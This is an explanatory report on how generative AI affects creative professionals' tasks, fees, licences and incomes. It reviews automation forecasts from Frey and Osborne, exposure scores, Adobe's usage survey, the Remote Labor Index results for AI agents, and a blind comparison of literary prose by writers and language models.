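# How AI affects creative professionals' work, income and sense of identity

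## How creative work is divided into tasks and paid for

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from an instruction. Since 2022, some clients and employers of illustrators, writers, translators, musicians, photographers and designers have used it for part of the work. How this affects any one person depends on which parts the software does and how the client pays for the rest.

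AI tools have changed quickly, so a survey from 2023 measured the effect of much weaker tools than those sold in late 2026. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public in 2022, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which writes text on request. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025), a study of British creative workers, calls ChatGPT's release a watershed in public awareness. Song and video generators followed in 2023 and 2024. The tools available in 2023 mostly returned one image or one passage at a time. As of late 2026, the main AI companies also sell agents, which work towards a goal over many steps, opening files, browsing the web and running other programs.

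There is no official register of creative professionals, so researchers have to decide who counts as one. *Copyright contracts and earnings of visual creators* (Kretschmer, Singh and colleagues, 2011) lists eight tests from the economics of culture, including income from art, reputation, formal qualifications and calling oneself an artist. It uses a test of working time, which counts people as professionals if they spend at least half of that time on creative work. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) applies the same test to writers. This test suits the study of AI better than an income test, which would exclude people once they had lost much of their paid work. Median income also depends on the definition used. Among the British visual creators surveyed in 2010 for the first study, it was £12,000 for all respondents, £16,000 for those who met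 the time test and £20,000 for those who earned at least half their income from art.

### One book cover, task by task

A task is one separable piece of a job. *The Book Cover* (Davies and Brazell, 2018) describes a commission from the illustrator's point of view, and the work it describes divides easily into tasks.

A book cover illustration starts with a brief, in which an art editor explains what the picture should show or what feeling it should have, where the title will go, and whether the printer will emboss or cut the cover. The illustrator gets a written brief more often than the book itself. Before she draws anything, she and the publisher should settle the fee, the rights, the delivery dates and what she receives if the publisher cancels or rejects the work. She then does research. *Fine Artists, Including Painters, Sculptors, and Illustrators*, an entry in the US government's O*NET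 OnLine database of occupations, lists photographing objects and places for reference among the tasks. Next, she sketches several ideas as thumbnails and works with the art editor to develop one or more of them into more finished roughs.

Several people at the publisher, including the marketing team, choose from the roughs. At Penguin (2021), the author gives an opinion towards the end and the art department makes the final decision. The illustrator then produces the finished art, which designers at Penguin usually want within two months of commissioning her. Marketing may still ask for corrections. After that, the publisher may use the picture only as allowed by the licence, which is her permission to reproduce it.

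Suppose that the job takes 30 hours, divided like this (the hours are invented):

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Brief, fee and licence talks | 3 |
| Research and reference | 4 |
| Thumbnails and roughs | 8 |
| Presenting roughs for the client's choice | 1 |
| Finished art | 11 |
| Corrections | 3 |

The task boundary is the line between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do at a given time. Either the artist or the client can move it. An illustrator might use AI to generate her own reference images, or the art editor might attach AI-generated rough sketches to the brief, so that the illustrator starts drawing at the finished-art stage.

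Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that a person does it with AI's help. Which label applies can depend on how large a task is being considered. An illustrator who has a generator make a cover's background and paints the figure herself has automated the background but augmented her work on the cover as a whole. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classed 57% of Claude's use as augmentation and 43% as automation, and its co-founder Jack Clark called the distinctions "subtle". In January 2026 Anthropic put augmentation at just over half of the conversations on its chat site, while automation dominated the traffic that customers' own programs send to the model. These figures count exchanges with a model and don't measure whether freelancers lost commissions.

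Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The usual measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which counts a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A separate category covers tasks that would first require extra software built around the model. If research and sketching are directly exposed, they account for two of the six tasks in the table, or 12 of the 30 hours. If AI halves the time they take, the illustrator saves 6 hours, a fifth of the job. An exposure of 40% by hours can therefore mean a time saving of only 20%, and it does not measure jobs lost.

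The scores are also less precise than they look. *GPTs are GPTs* used task labels from its own research team and from annotators experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, which is a different skill from judging a book cover. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) objects that such ratings don't show how the rater reached the score. The scores also depend on which tasks are listed. O*NET OnLine puts illustrators in one occupation with sculptors, blacksmiths and ice carvers, and its 28 tasks include cleaning paintings with solvents and bending materials into shape. An average over those tasks is a poor guide to the position of someone who draws covers all year.

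Displacement happens when a person loses paid work because a client or employer uses AI. Some economists use the word only for the net fall in demand for labour, after counting any new work that offsets the losses, as *The Capability Ladder* (2026) does. That net figure describes a whole occupation, so it can be zero even when an individual illustrator loses half her clients.

Devaluation means that the work continues at lower pay per piece or per hour, and one can fall without the other. Say the cover paid £500 for 30 hours, or £16.67 an hour. If the publisher now generates the research and roughs and offers £300 for the remaining 18 hours, her hourly pay stays the same, but she earns £200 less per cover and needs more covers to make the same income. If the publisher offers £300 but still expects the whole job, and AI saves her only the 6 hours above, she works 24 hours and earns £12.50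 an hour.

### Salaries, fees, licences and royalties

A salaried designer earns the same whether a cover takes 30 hours or 18, so the employer benefits from any time AI saves. Katell and colleagues point out that a freelancer on a commission fee, a fixed sum for the piece, keeps the saved time. She has this advantage as long as the fee doesn't fall. Freelancers on a day rate earn less for a job they finish faster. A photographer who finishes a five-day job in three days, for example, invoices for only three.

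Illustrators can earn money from licences as well as from the fee for creating a picture. According to the British Copyright Council's *Illustrations*, they generally keep the copyright and allow a defined use for a set period and territory. Creative Boom's *Top illustration agencies share their tips on negotiating contracts* describes a cover that the agency Handsome Frank licensed for a British hardback only. The book did well, and the illustrator was paid again for the paperback and audiobook, and then for the American, German, Spanish and Polish editions. Under a work-for-hire contract, in which the client owns the picture outright, she would have received none of these extra payments. Clara Marcus of the agency Jacky Winter Group suggests charging 250 to 400% of the creation fee for a full transfer of copyright, which on a £500 fee is £1,250 to £2,000. She also warns about clauses that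 allow "derivative use", since a client could rely on one to train a model on the artwork and generate the next picture. British copyright law protects the image but not the style, so others can copy an illustrator's style even if she keeps the copyright.

A royalty is a share of each sale, and Penguin acknowledges that it can take a long time to reach an illustrator. Publishers may pay writers an advance against future royalties, but Thomas and colleagues found that almost half of British authors had never received one. The share of authors reporting buy-outs, single payments for all rights, rose from 25% in their 2018 survey to 32%. AI-generated songs can also reduce everyone's share when a streaming service pays royalties from a common pool.

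Most creative workers combine several types of income. Arts for LA's *The State of Creative Work*, a survey of 2,000 American creative workers in early 2025, found that half of those with creative income had freelanced in the previous year, 40% had held a full-time payroll job and 16% had received royalties or licence fees. The average was 14.9 freelance engagements in a year.

That pattern makes losses hard to see. A publisher's payroll shows when a staff designer is laid off, but no contract ends when an art editor generates a cover with AI instead of commissioning one. An illustrator whose commissions fall from 40 a year to 25 is still self-employed, and she may never learn why she gets less work. Kretschmer and colleagues note that Britain's Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings leaves out the self-employed, who are the large majority of visual creators. Labour statistics that record one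 main job also miss most short contracts, so researchers have looked for the losses in the records of freelance platforms.

### Incomes before generative AI

Creative incomes were low and unequal well before 2022. Kretschmer and colleagues found that in 2009/10 the median British illustrator earned £15,723 and the median photographer £15,000, compared with a national median wage of £21,320. The illustrators' figure is based on 66 people, so it is less precise than it looks. The top 7% of visual creators earned about 40% of the group's total income. Earnings peaked between the ages of 35 and 44, much earlier than in salaried jobs.

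In a survey that closed in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Thomas and colleagues found that British authors who spend at least half their working time writing had median self-employed earnings of £7,000 from writing. The 2006 median, adjusted for inflation, was £17,608. Over the same period, the share who earned their whole income from writing fell from 40% to 19%. The Bookseller's *Write on* questions the headline figure because only 2,759 of the 60,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it, and they may not resemble those who answered earlier rounds. This caution is fair, but it applies more to the size of the fall than to the low level of earnings.

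American authors' incomes, by contrast, rose. Publishers Weekly's *Author incomes post small gains* (2023) reports that full-time, established authors earned a median of $23,329 in 2022, 21% more than in 2018. Their median earnings from books alone were $12,000. O*NET OnLine lists a much higher median wage of $60,560 for fine artists and illustrators in 2024, but that figure covers only people who have an employer.

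The next British survey of visual artists, *New Report* (2024) from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, puts the median self-employed income of artists who meet the time test at £12,500 in 2023, down 47.5% from 2010 after inflation. The lead researchers, Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, cite Covid-19 and Brexit among many causes besides AI. Public image generators had existed for little more than one of those thirteen years, so they can hardly explain most of the fall.

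### Commissions multiplied by the fee

Leaving licences aside, a freelancer's income is the number of commissions times the fee. An illustrator with 40 commissions at £500 earns £20,000. If clients use AI for the 15 simplest jobs, she has 25 left and earns £12,500. If she keeps all 40 but the fee drops to £300, she earns £12,000, slightly less than if she had lost the 15 jobs. She would need about 67 commissions at £300 to earn £20,000 again.

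Whether she can manage 67 commissions depends on how long each cover takes. At 30 hours a cover, her 40 commissions took 1,200 hours, and 67 would take about 2,000. If the publisher supplies the research and roughs, each cover takes 18 hours and all 67 take about 1,200, the same as her 40 did. If she does the whole job and AI saves her 6 hours on each cover, she works about 1,600 hours. These totals exclude the unpaid time she spends finding 27 more commissions.

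Her income can still rise after a 40% cut in her fee, but only if the number of commissions grows by more than two-thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). If she went from 40 commissions to 80 at £300 each, she would earn £24,000. Such growth is plausible, because a self-publishing novelist who could never afford £500 for a cover might pay £300. But the same novelist might generate the cover at home, or hire a newcomer whom the tools have brought into the trade. If total orders and the number of illustrators both double, she is back to 40 commissions and earns £12,000.

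### Separating AI from everything else

Incomes change for many reasons at once, so a fall after 2022 is by itself weak evidence of AI's effect. Difference-in-differences compares how an affected group and a less affected group changed after an event. Suppose that illustrators on a freelance platform averaged 10 jobs a month before image generators became publicly available and 7 afterwards, while wedding photographers went from 10 to 9. The photographers' loss of 1 job stands in for the effect of anything that hit both groups, such as a weak economy. Subtracting it from the illustrators' loss of 3 leaves an estimated loss of 2 jobs a month due to the generators.

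The subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. If the illustrators had averaged 12 jobs a year earlier and the photographers 10, the illustrators were already losing 2 jobs relative to the photographers, and the whole estimate could reflect that earlier trend. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) documents this problem in American data, where unemployment risk in the occupations most exposed to language models began to rise before ChatGPT's launch. The pattern held with other exposure scores, built from Anthropic's figures on automation and augmentation. A careful study therefore follows both groups for some time before the event. It also needs a comparison group that AI has not affected, directly or indirectly. If illustrators short of work start photographing weddings, the photographers lose jobs too, and the method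 understates the generators' effect.

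## The forecasts that creative work would be automated last

Before image generators opened to the public in 2022, the best-known forecast of automation put illustrators, writers and designers among the workers computers were least likely to replace. Economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne published it at Oxford in 2013 as *The Future of Employment*. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two, but put most arts occupations in the low-risk group. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, they asked what humans would be "still good for" and answered with creativity and social intelligence.

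### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne started with the 2010 version of the O*NET database, which described 903 occupations. They merged these to match the official employment figures and dropped occupations that lacked data. That left 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of American jobs.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt surest about. After reading an occupation's job description and task list, they gave it a 1 if they thought existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and fashion designers got a 0.

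To score the rest, Frey and Osborne needed traits that all 702 occupations shared. They argued that three kinds of work were still hard to automate: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They called these bottlenecks and measured them with nine O*NET ratings. Two measured creative intelligence. "Originality" is the ability to come up with unusual or clever ideas, and "fine arts" is knowledge of the theory and techniques behind music, dance, visual art, drama and sculpture.

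A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, turned each occupation's nine ratings into a score, f. It then converted the score into a probability that the occupation was automatable, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^−f). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. The classifier could detect combinations, such as a rating that matters only when another is high. Frey and Osborne tested it by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time.

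These are some of the results. Rank 1 is the occupation least open to automation.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Rank of 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 1.5% | 72 |
| Photographers | 2.1% | 91 |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 123 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% | 131 |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | 161 |
| Film and video editors | 31% | 244 |
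| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 265 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 84% | 481 |
| Technical writers | 89% | 526 |

The probabilities for artistic jobs rested on less evidence about the arts than their decimal places suggest. Only three of the 70 labelled occupations belong to the official group for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media: fashion designers, athletes and technical writers. The researchers did not label illustrators, photographers, novelists or musicians. Those occupations got low probabilities because their nine ratings resembled those of other jobs labelled 0.

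The 89% is also weaker evidence than it looks. It measures how well the classifier reproduced the researchers' own labels, which nobody could yet check against what actually happened. If the researchers were wrong to think that creativity prevents automation, that mistake would have affected both how they labelled the occupations and which ratings they chose, and the classifier would have reproduced it.

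Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the following decades unless programs could be made to recognise which new things are any good. They thought this would be difficult because somebody would have to state human taste clearly enough to encode it, and taste differs between cultures and changes over time. They accepted that computers could already produce new things, and mentioned AARON, a drawing program with work in galleries around the world, and David Cope's EMI, which composed music in the manner of particular composers.

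### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers asked about occupations and about particular feats, such as writing a hit song. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in mid-2016, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. For each feat, they combined the answers to find the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do it.

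These researchers expected a machine to produce a song good enough for the American Top 40 in 11.4 years, towards the end of 2027. They expected a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift, in 10.8 years, and a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list in 33 years, in 2049. So they did not expect all creative work to be automated last. They expected the hit song at about the same time as self-driving lorries (2027) and before machines could work in retail (2031), but the bestseller only four years before robot surgeons (2053).

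In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked many of the 2016 survey's questions again, and the forecast date for AI writing a bestseller moved to 2034 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They compare this with 2059 for the 2016 survey, rather than the published 2049, because they re-analysed the old answers with a different way of combining forecasts, which alone made the date ten years later. The wording had also changed, from what would be "feasible" to what somebody would have "achieved and made public". That is a harder test and should have led to a later date, so it can't explain why the forecast became earlier.

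A bigger problem is that each date was based on only a few people's answers. In one version of the 2019 question, 17 researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an AI-written bestseller to reach 50%. Their median answer was 15 years, down from 30 among the 15 people who answered that version in 2016, but the 2019 answers ranged from 3 to 1,000 years. For the Top 40 song, the median fell from 10 years to 5.5, with 14 people answering in 2019. Neither change is statistically significant.

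In autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could produce a song that passes for a popular musician's, which is close to the 2016 forecast. They expected AI to be able to write a bestseller within ten years, but to need 17 years to be able to wire a new house. The 2016 survey had forecast the bestseller for 2049.

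Some people still expected creative work to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media was the fifth most common group, with 39 answers, while computing and mathematics came first, with 91.

A working writer could have learned little about her future income from even an accurate forecast of when AI would write a bestseller. The surveys covered the top of each trade, but most paid writing and illustration only has to be good enough for one client. Clients can stop commissioning product descriptions or simple spot illustrations many years before any program writes a bestseller.

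### Exposure scores and the new order

By 2018 economists were also publishing scores that estimated how many of a job's tasks, or of the abilities it requires, AI could affect, rather than whether a computer could do the whole job. New scores for language models followed in 2023.

The most widely used exposure measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In the version that Anthropic uses, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, four scoring 1, four scoring 0.5 and two scoring 0, has an exposure of 60%. Writers and authors scored above 80%.

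Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from human abilities instead of tasks. Online workers rated how closely ten uses of AI, including language modelling and image generation, related to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as written expression or finger dexterity. An occupation scores high for a given use of AI if it relies heavily on abilities closely related to that use. For language modelling, telemarketers scored highest, with university teachers of literature and history close behind.

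The order did not simply reverse, because Frey and Osborne had already ranked telemarketers as the most automatable of 702 occupations. The surprise was university teachers, to whom the 2013 study gave a 3.2% probability of automation. It gave writers 3.8%. Both groups rose because the new scores covered software that handles language and did not treat originality as a barrier. Occupations made up of reading and writing scored high, however inventive the writing had to be, while manual occupations scored low. The 3.8% for writers can't be compared with the 80%, because the first was the chance that computers could do every part of the job and the second was the share of tasks that a language model could speed up.

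In 2026 Anthropic published a score called observed exposure, which counts a task only if *GPTs are GPTs* rates it as feasible for AI and it turns up often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude automates count fully, and tasks where it assists a person count half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematics, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation at 75%, and data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers had no observed exposure, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders, dishwashers and lifeguards. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had given restaurant cooks a 96% probability of automation, motorcycle mechanics 79%, bartenders and dishwashers 77%, lifeguards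 67% and programmers 48%. They also found that the jobs most at risk were badly paid, whereas workers in Anthropic's most exposed quarter earned 47% more than those with no exposure. Part of the contrast comes from what each study measured, since chatbot records would not capture work done by a dishwashing robot.

For creative occupations, the gap between theoretical and observed exposure is hard to interpret. In the 30-hour book cover example, research (4 hours) and sketching (8 hours) made up a theoretical exposure of 40%. If people often use Claude to help with this kind of research but hardly ever for sketching, research counts at half weight, as 2 hours, and sketching counts as zero, so observed exposure is about 7%. That could mean that AI has barely affected the illustrator's work, or equally that art editors are generating the sketches in Midjourney, which Anthropic's data doesn't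 cover. The measure probably works better for copywriters, whose product is text.

### Why the forecasts had the order wrong

Frey and Osborne's main argument was that nobody could write down what makes a picture good. Commissioned work turned out not to require this, because a book cover brief has many acceptable answers and an art editor can generate twenty pictures and use her own taste to pick one. Automated driving doesn't allow this kind of selection, since a lorry's computer can't make several attempts at a junction and keep the best. Frey and Osborne also saw disagreement about what is good as an obstacle, but it matters much less when only one client has to be satisfied.

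The generators also learned a good deal of ordinary taste from examples, because the web held billions of captioned pictures and an enormous amount of prose that people had made for other people. Frey and Osborne knew how powerful this kind of learning was. They described how Google could use United Nations documents translated by experts to measure and improve its translation software, and they foresaw programs that would learn to write code from large databases of code. They didn't extend the idea to pictures or stories. Data alone can't explain the new order of automation, because cameras can also record huge amounts of driving, but creative work had a high tolerance for failed attempts as well as plentiful examples.

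Forecasters also wrongly assumed that tasks hard for people would be hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing the difficulty, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

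Frey and Osborne partly accounted for this, since they listed perception and handling among their bottlenecks. But they measured both by how hard tasks are for people. O*NET's rating for manual dexterity puts screwing in a light bulb at the low end, packing oranges quickly in the middle and open-heart surgery at the top. Packing oranges may be very difficult for a robot. The researchers had labelled housekeeping cleaners and waiters as not automatable, yet the classifier gave them 69% and 94% probabilities of automation, presumably because neither job scores high on such ratings. The originality rating has the same flaw in reverse, because inventing a striking image is hard for most people but not necessarily for a program trained on billions of images.

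AI's ability is also uneven among tasks that look alike. Early image generators, for example, could paint a convincing sunset but misspell the title underneath it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this unevenness the "jagged frontier" after a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On a set of tasks that included proposing ideas for a new shoe, graders rated the work of consultants with GPT-4 more than 40% higher than the work of those without it. On a business case that required combining figures with interview notes, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers had chosen that case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, though the tasks seemed about equally difficult to people. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the experiment can't show where the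 frontier lies now, but it shows why a single rating for a whole occupation is misleading.

All of these explanations came after the event, when it is easy to find reasons. The tolerance for failed attempts seems the best one for judging a new case, because it also distinguishes between tasks within one commission. An art editor can simply discard a bad rough, but a wrong detail in the finished art must be corrected.

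### Feasibility, job losses and tests of the scores

In their 2013 study, Frey and Osborne estimated what the technology could do and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. Critics often misread the study as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear. Its probabilities refer to complete automation, so an illustrator could lose her research and sketching to AI without contradicting the 4.2%. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, even the best agents still often fall short of professional work.

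This defence works for the individual figures but not for the order in which Frey and Osborne expected automation to arrive. They predicted a first wave in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown, and a later wave once engineers had overcome the obstacles to automating creative and social tasks. They concluded that low-skilled workers would need to acquire creative and social skills. Anyone who trained as an illustrator on that advice was relying on the predicted order being right, and image generators reached the public only nine years after the paper.

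Scores of this kind have a poor record as forecasts of job losses. Frey and Osborne adapted their method from research on offshoring, including work by the economist Alan Blinder, who used O*NET descriptions to rate how easily each job could move abroad. According to Anthropic, one prominent attempt to rate jobs this way marked about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but most of them were still growing healthily a decade later.

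Anthropic first tested its observed exposure score against the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while the theoretical score from *GPTs are GPTs* showed no such relationship. This is weak support because it compares one forecast with another, and Anthropic notes that past government projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

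The next test used actual outcomes. Anthropic used difference-in-differences to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release. It found no clear change in the gap and estimates that the method would detect a rise of about 1 percentage point. That makes a sudden collapse of exposed occupations unlikely during the period studied. The result is much weaker evidence about freelancers, because they don't count as unemployed when they lose only some of their commissions.

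The only sign of an effect was among young workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting a new job in an exposed occupation was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. There was no such fall among workers over 25. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a similar pattern in American payroll records in 2025. Employment in exposed occupations fell by 6 to 16% in the same age group, mostly because employers hired fewer people. But some of the young people in Anthropic's data may have stayed in their old jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to college. The earlier finding that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was already rising before ChatGPT's launch is another reason not to attribute the whole decline to AI.

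## What AI does in a creative project, from brainstorming to finished work

Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) examines the work task by task, whereas exposure scores average over a whole occupation and can't show which parts of a commission AI does. Adobe, which sells generative AI tools, concludes that AI helps most at the start of a project, when people look for ideas, and at the end, when they clean up the result. It argues that the work in between has grown and consists largely of judgement: choosing among options, directing, negotiating with the client and answering for how the piece was made.

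If that is right, experienced creatives keep the part of the job that depends most on experience. But Adobe's evidence is mainly about what people use AI for, and only tests of finished work can show what AI can do on its own.

### Which tasks creatives use AI for

Adobe surveyed 1,433 people in the United States and Britain over four days in April 2026, without naming itself as the company behind it. Of these, 606 were professionals, whose main paid work was creative. The other 827 were "creators", a group that includes hobbyists and people who sell some work on the side. Most of the figures below count people who reported substantial use of AI for the task.

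| Task | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Removing distracting backgrounds | US photo professionals | 57.6% |
| Combining several images | US photo professionals | 50.0% |
| Visual effects | US video creators | 48.6% |
| Retouching colour and tone | US photo professionals | 45.1% |
| Reviews with collaborators | All US professionals | 24.1% |
| Filming | US video professionals | 13.3% |
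| Planning camera and lighting set-up | US video professionals | 8.3% |
| Setting up cameras and lights | US photo professionals | 8.1% |

The table omits brainstorming because Adobe published opinions about it but no usage figure. Among American professionals, 84.8% felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming and 81.7% thought AI had the skill for it. Adobe also reports that use is high, and that brainstorming was the only task to score high on creativity, enjoyment, use and positive feeling. This seems to conflict with another of Adobe's conclusions, that people hand AI the time-consuming work in which they express least of their craft, because that description hardly fits coming up with ideas, though it does fit tasks like cutting out backgrounds.

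How much professionals use AI for a task is also a poor guide to how well AI can do it. One photographer may remove a background with AI and then repair half of it by hand, while another avoids a tool that works well because her client forbids it. The low figures for cameras and lights also don't capture the most drastic effect AI can have on that task, which is to make it unnecessary. If a shop generates a picture of its perfume bottle, the photographer who would have lit and shot it has no AI use to report.

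The survey also reached only people who were still working or making things, so the professional group leaves out anyone who had left the trade for lack of commissions. Adobe doesn't say how many of the 403 American professionals were photographers, but if there were 60, the 57.6% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That is too small to explain the gap between 58% and 8%, but the true order of the top few tasks could easily be different.

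### Whole commissions done by AI agents

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring ability, because it gives AI agents whole commissions and has people judge the results. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it mostly from jobs that clients had already paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240, each with a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

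The researchers left out work that requires physical presence (such as local photography), a team, or conversations with the client. They also left out copywriting and content writing, the latter because AI could already do many of the projects. The index therefore provides little evidence about copywriters and excludes the collaborative tasks that most of Adobe's respondents do without AI.

Most of the rest is creative in a broad sense. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* lists video and animation at 13% of projects, 3D modelling at 12%, graphic design at 11%, games and audio at 10% each, architecture at 7% and product design at 6%. Mazeika and colleagues count music composition separately, at roughly 6%. Video, graphics, games, audio and music together make up about half the index, and adding 3D modelling, architecture and product design brings the share to three-quarters.

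Three trained evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Their evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but because almost every project failed, this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' later checks are more convincing. They re-examined every success. They also judged another 50 comparisons themselves and found none that an evaluator had wrongly failed.

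In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Many failures had little to do with taste. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A submission could have several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects a house looked different from one view to the next, or the drawings were made of childish geometric shapes.

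Most of the few successes were also creative work, especially sound and images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and designed logos. Manus also produced two acceptable Halloween advertisements from a client's recipe photographs.

By mid-2026 the best score had reached 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic announced its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new model scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

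Better models account for only part of the early rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that agents could spend at most $30 on a project in 2025. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. The cost matters to clients, even if the source of the improvement doesn't. Half the projects had cost $200 or less when a person did them, so an agent that spends $150 on one of these saves the client little, especially if the result fails.

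Some of the mid-2026 failures were much harder to spot than an eight-second video. One brief called for redesigning a client's engagement ring around a stone of a different cut. Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional on close inspection. For a bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made by an image generator, but the 3D model that was supposed to underlie it was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would not have known about the problem until the builder opened the file.

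Neither Anthropic's table nor the Center for AI Safety's update breaks down scores by type of project, so the 41.3% could combine very different rates for logos and animated films. In the mid-2026 results, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The Center for AI Safety says the models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

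Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, object that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace a whole profession. An agent in the index starts with a complete brief and stops at its first submission. It doesn't have to do the other work in the earlier book cover example, such as settling the licence, presenting roughs to a marketing team or making the corrections the author wants in week seven.

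### Literary prose judged blind

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 trained writers with three language models on prose, which the index mostly leaves out. All but one of the writers had completed or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing, and several had book contracts. Each task was to write 200 to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Alice Munro or Ottessa Moshfegh. The writers received twenty extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what happens in a real passage. They earned $75 per piece and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each of fifty authors, producing 150 human passages.

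GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and wrote one passage per author. For each of 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on that author's complete books, after removing the passage it would later have to recreate.

Judges then saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose the better written one, without being told where either came from. For a second question, about style, they also saw the author's original. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 college-educated lay readers judged each pair. Writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often the majority chose the AI passage.

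| | Trained writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The trained writers chose the human passage in 124 of 150 pairs when the models worked from instructions alone, but chose the AI passage in 56 of 90 pairs after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts use to recognise AI prose.

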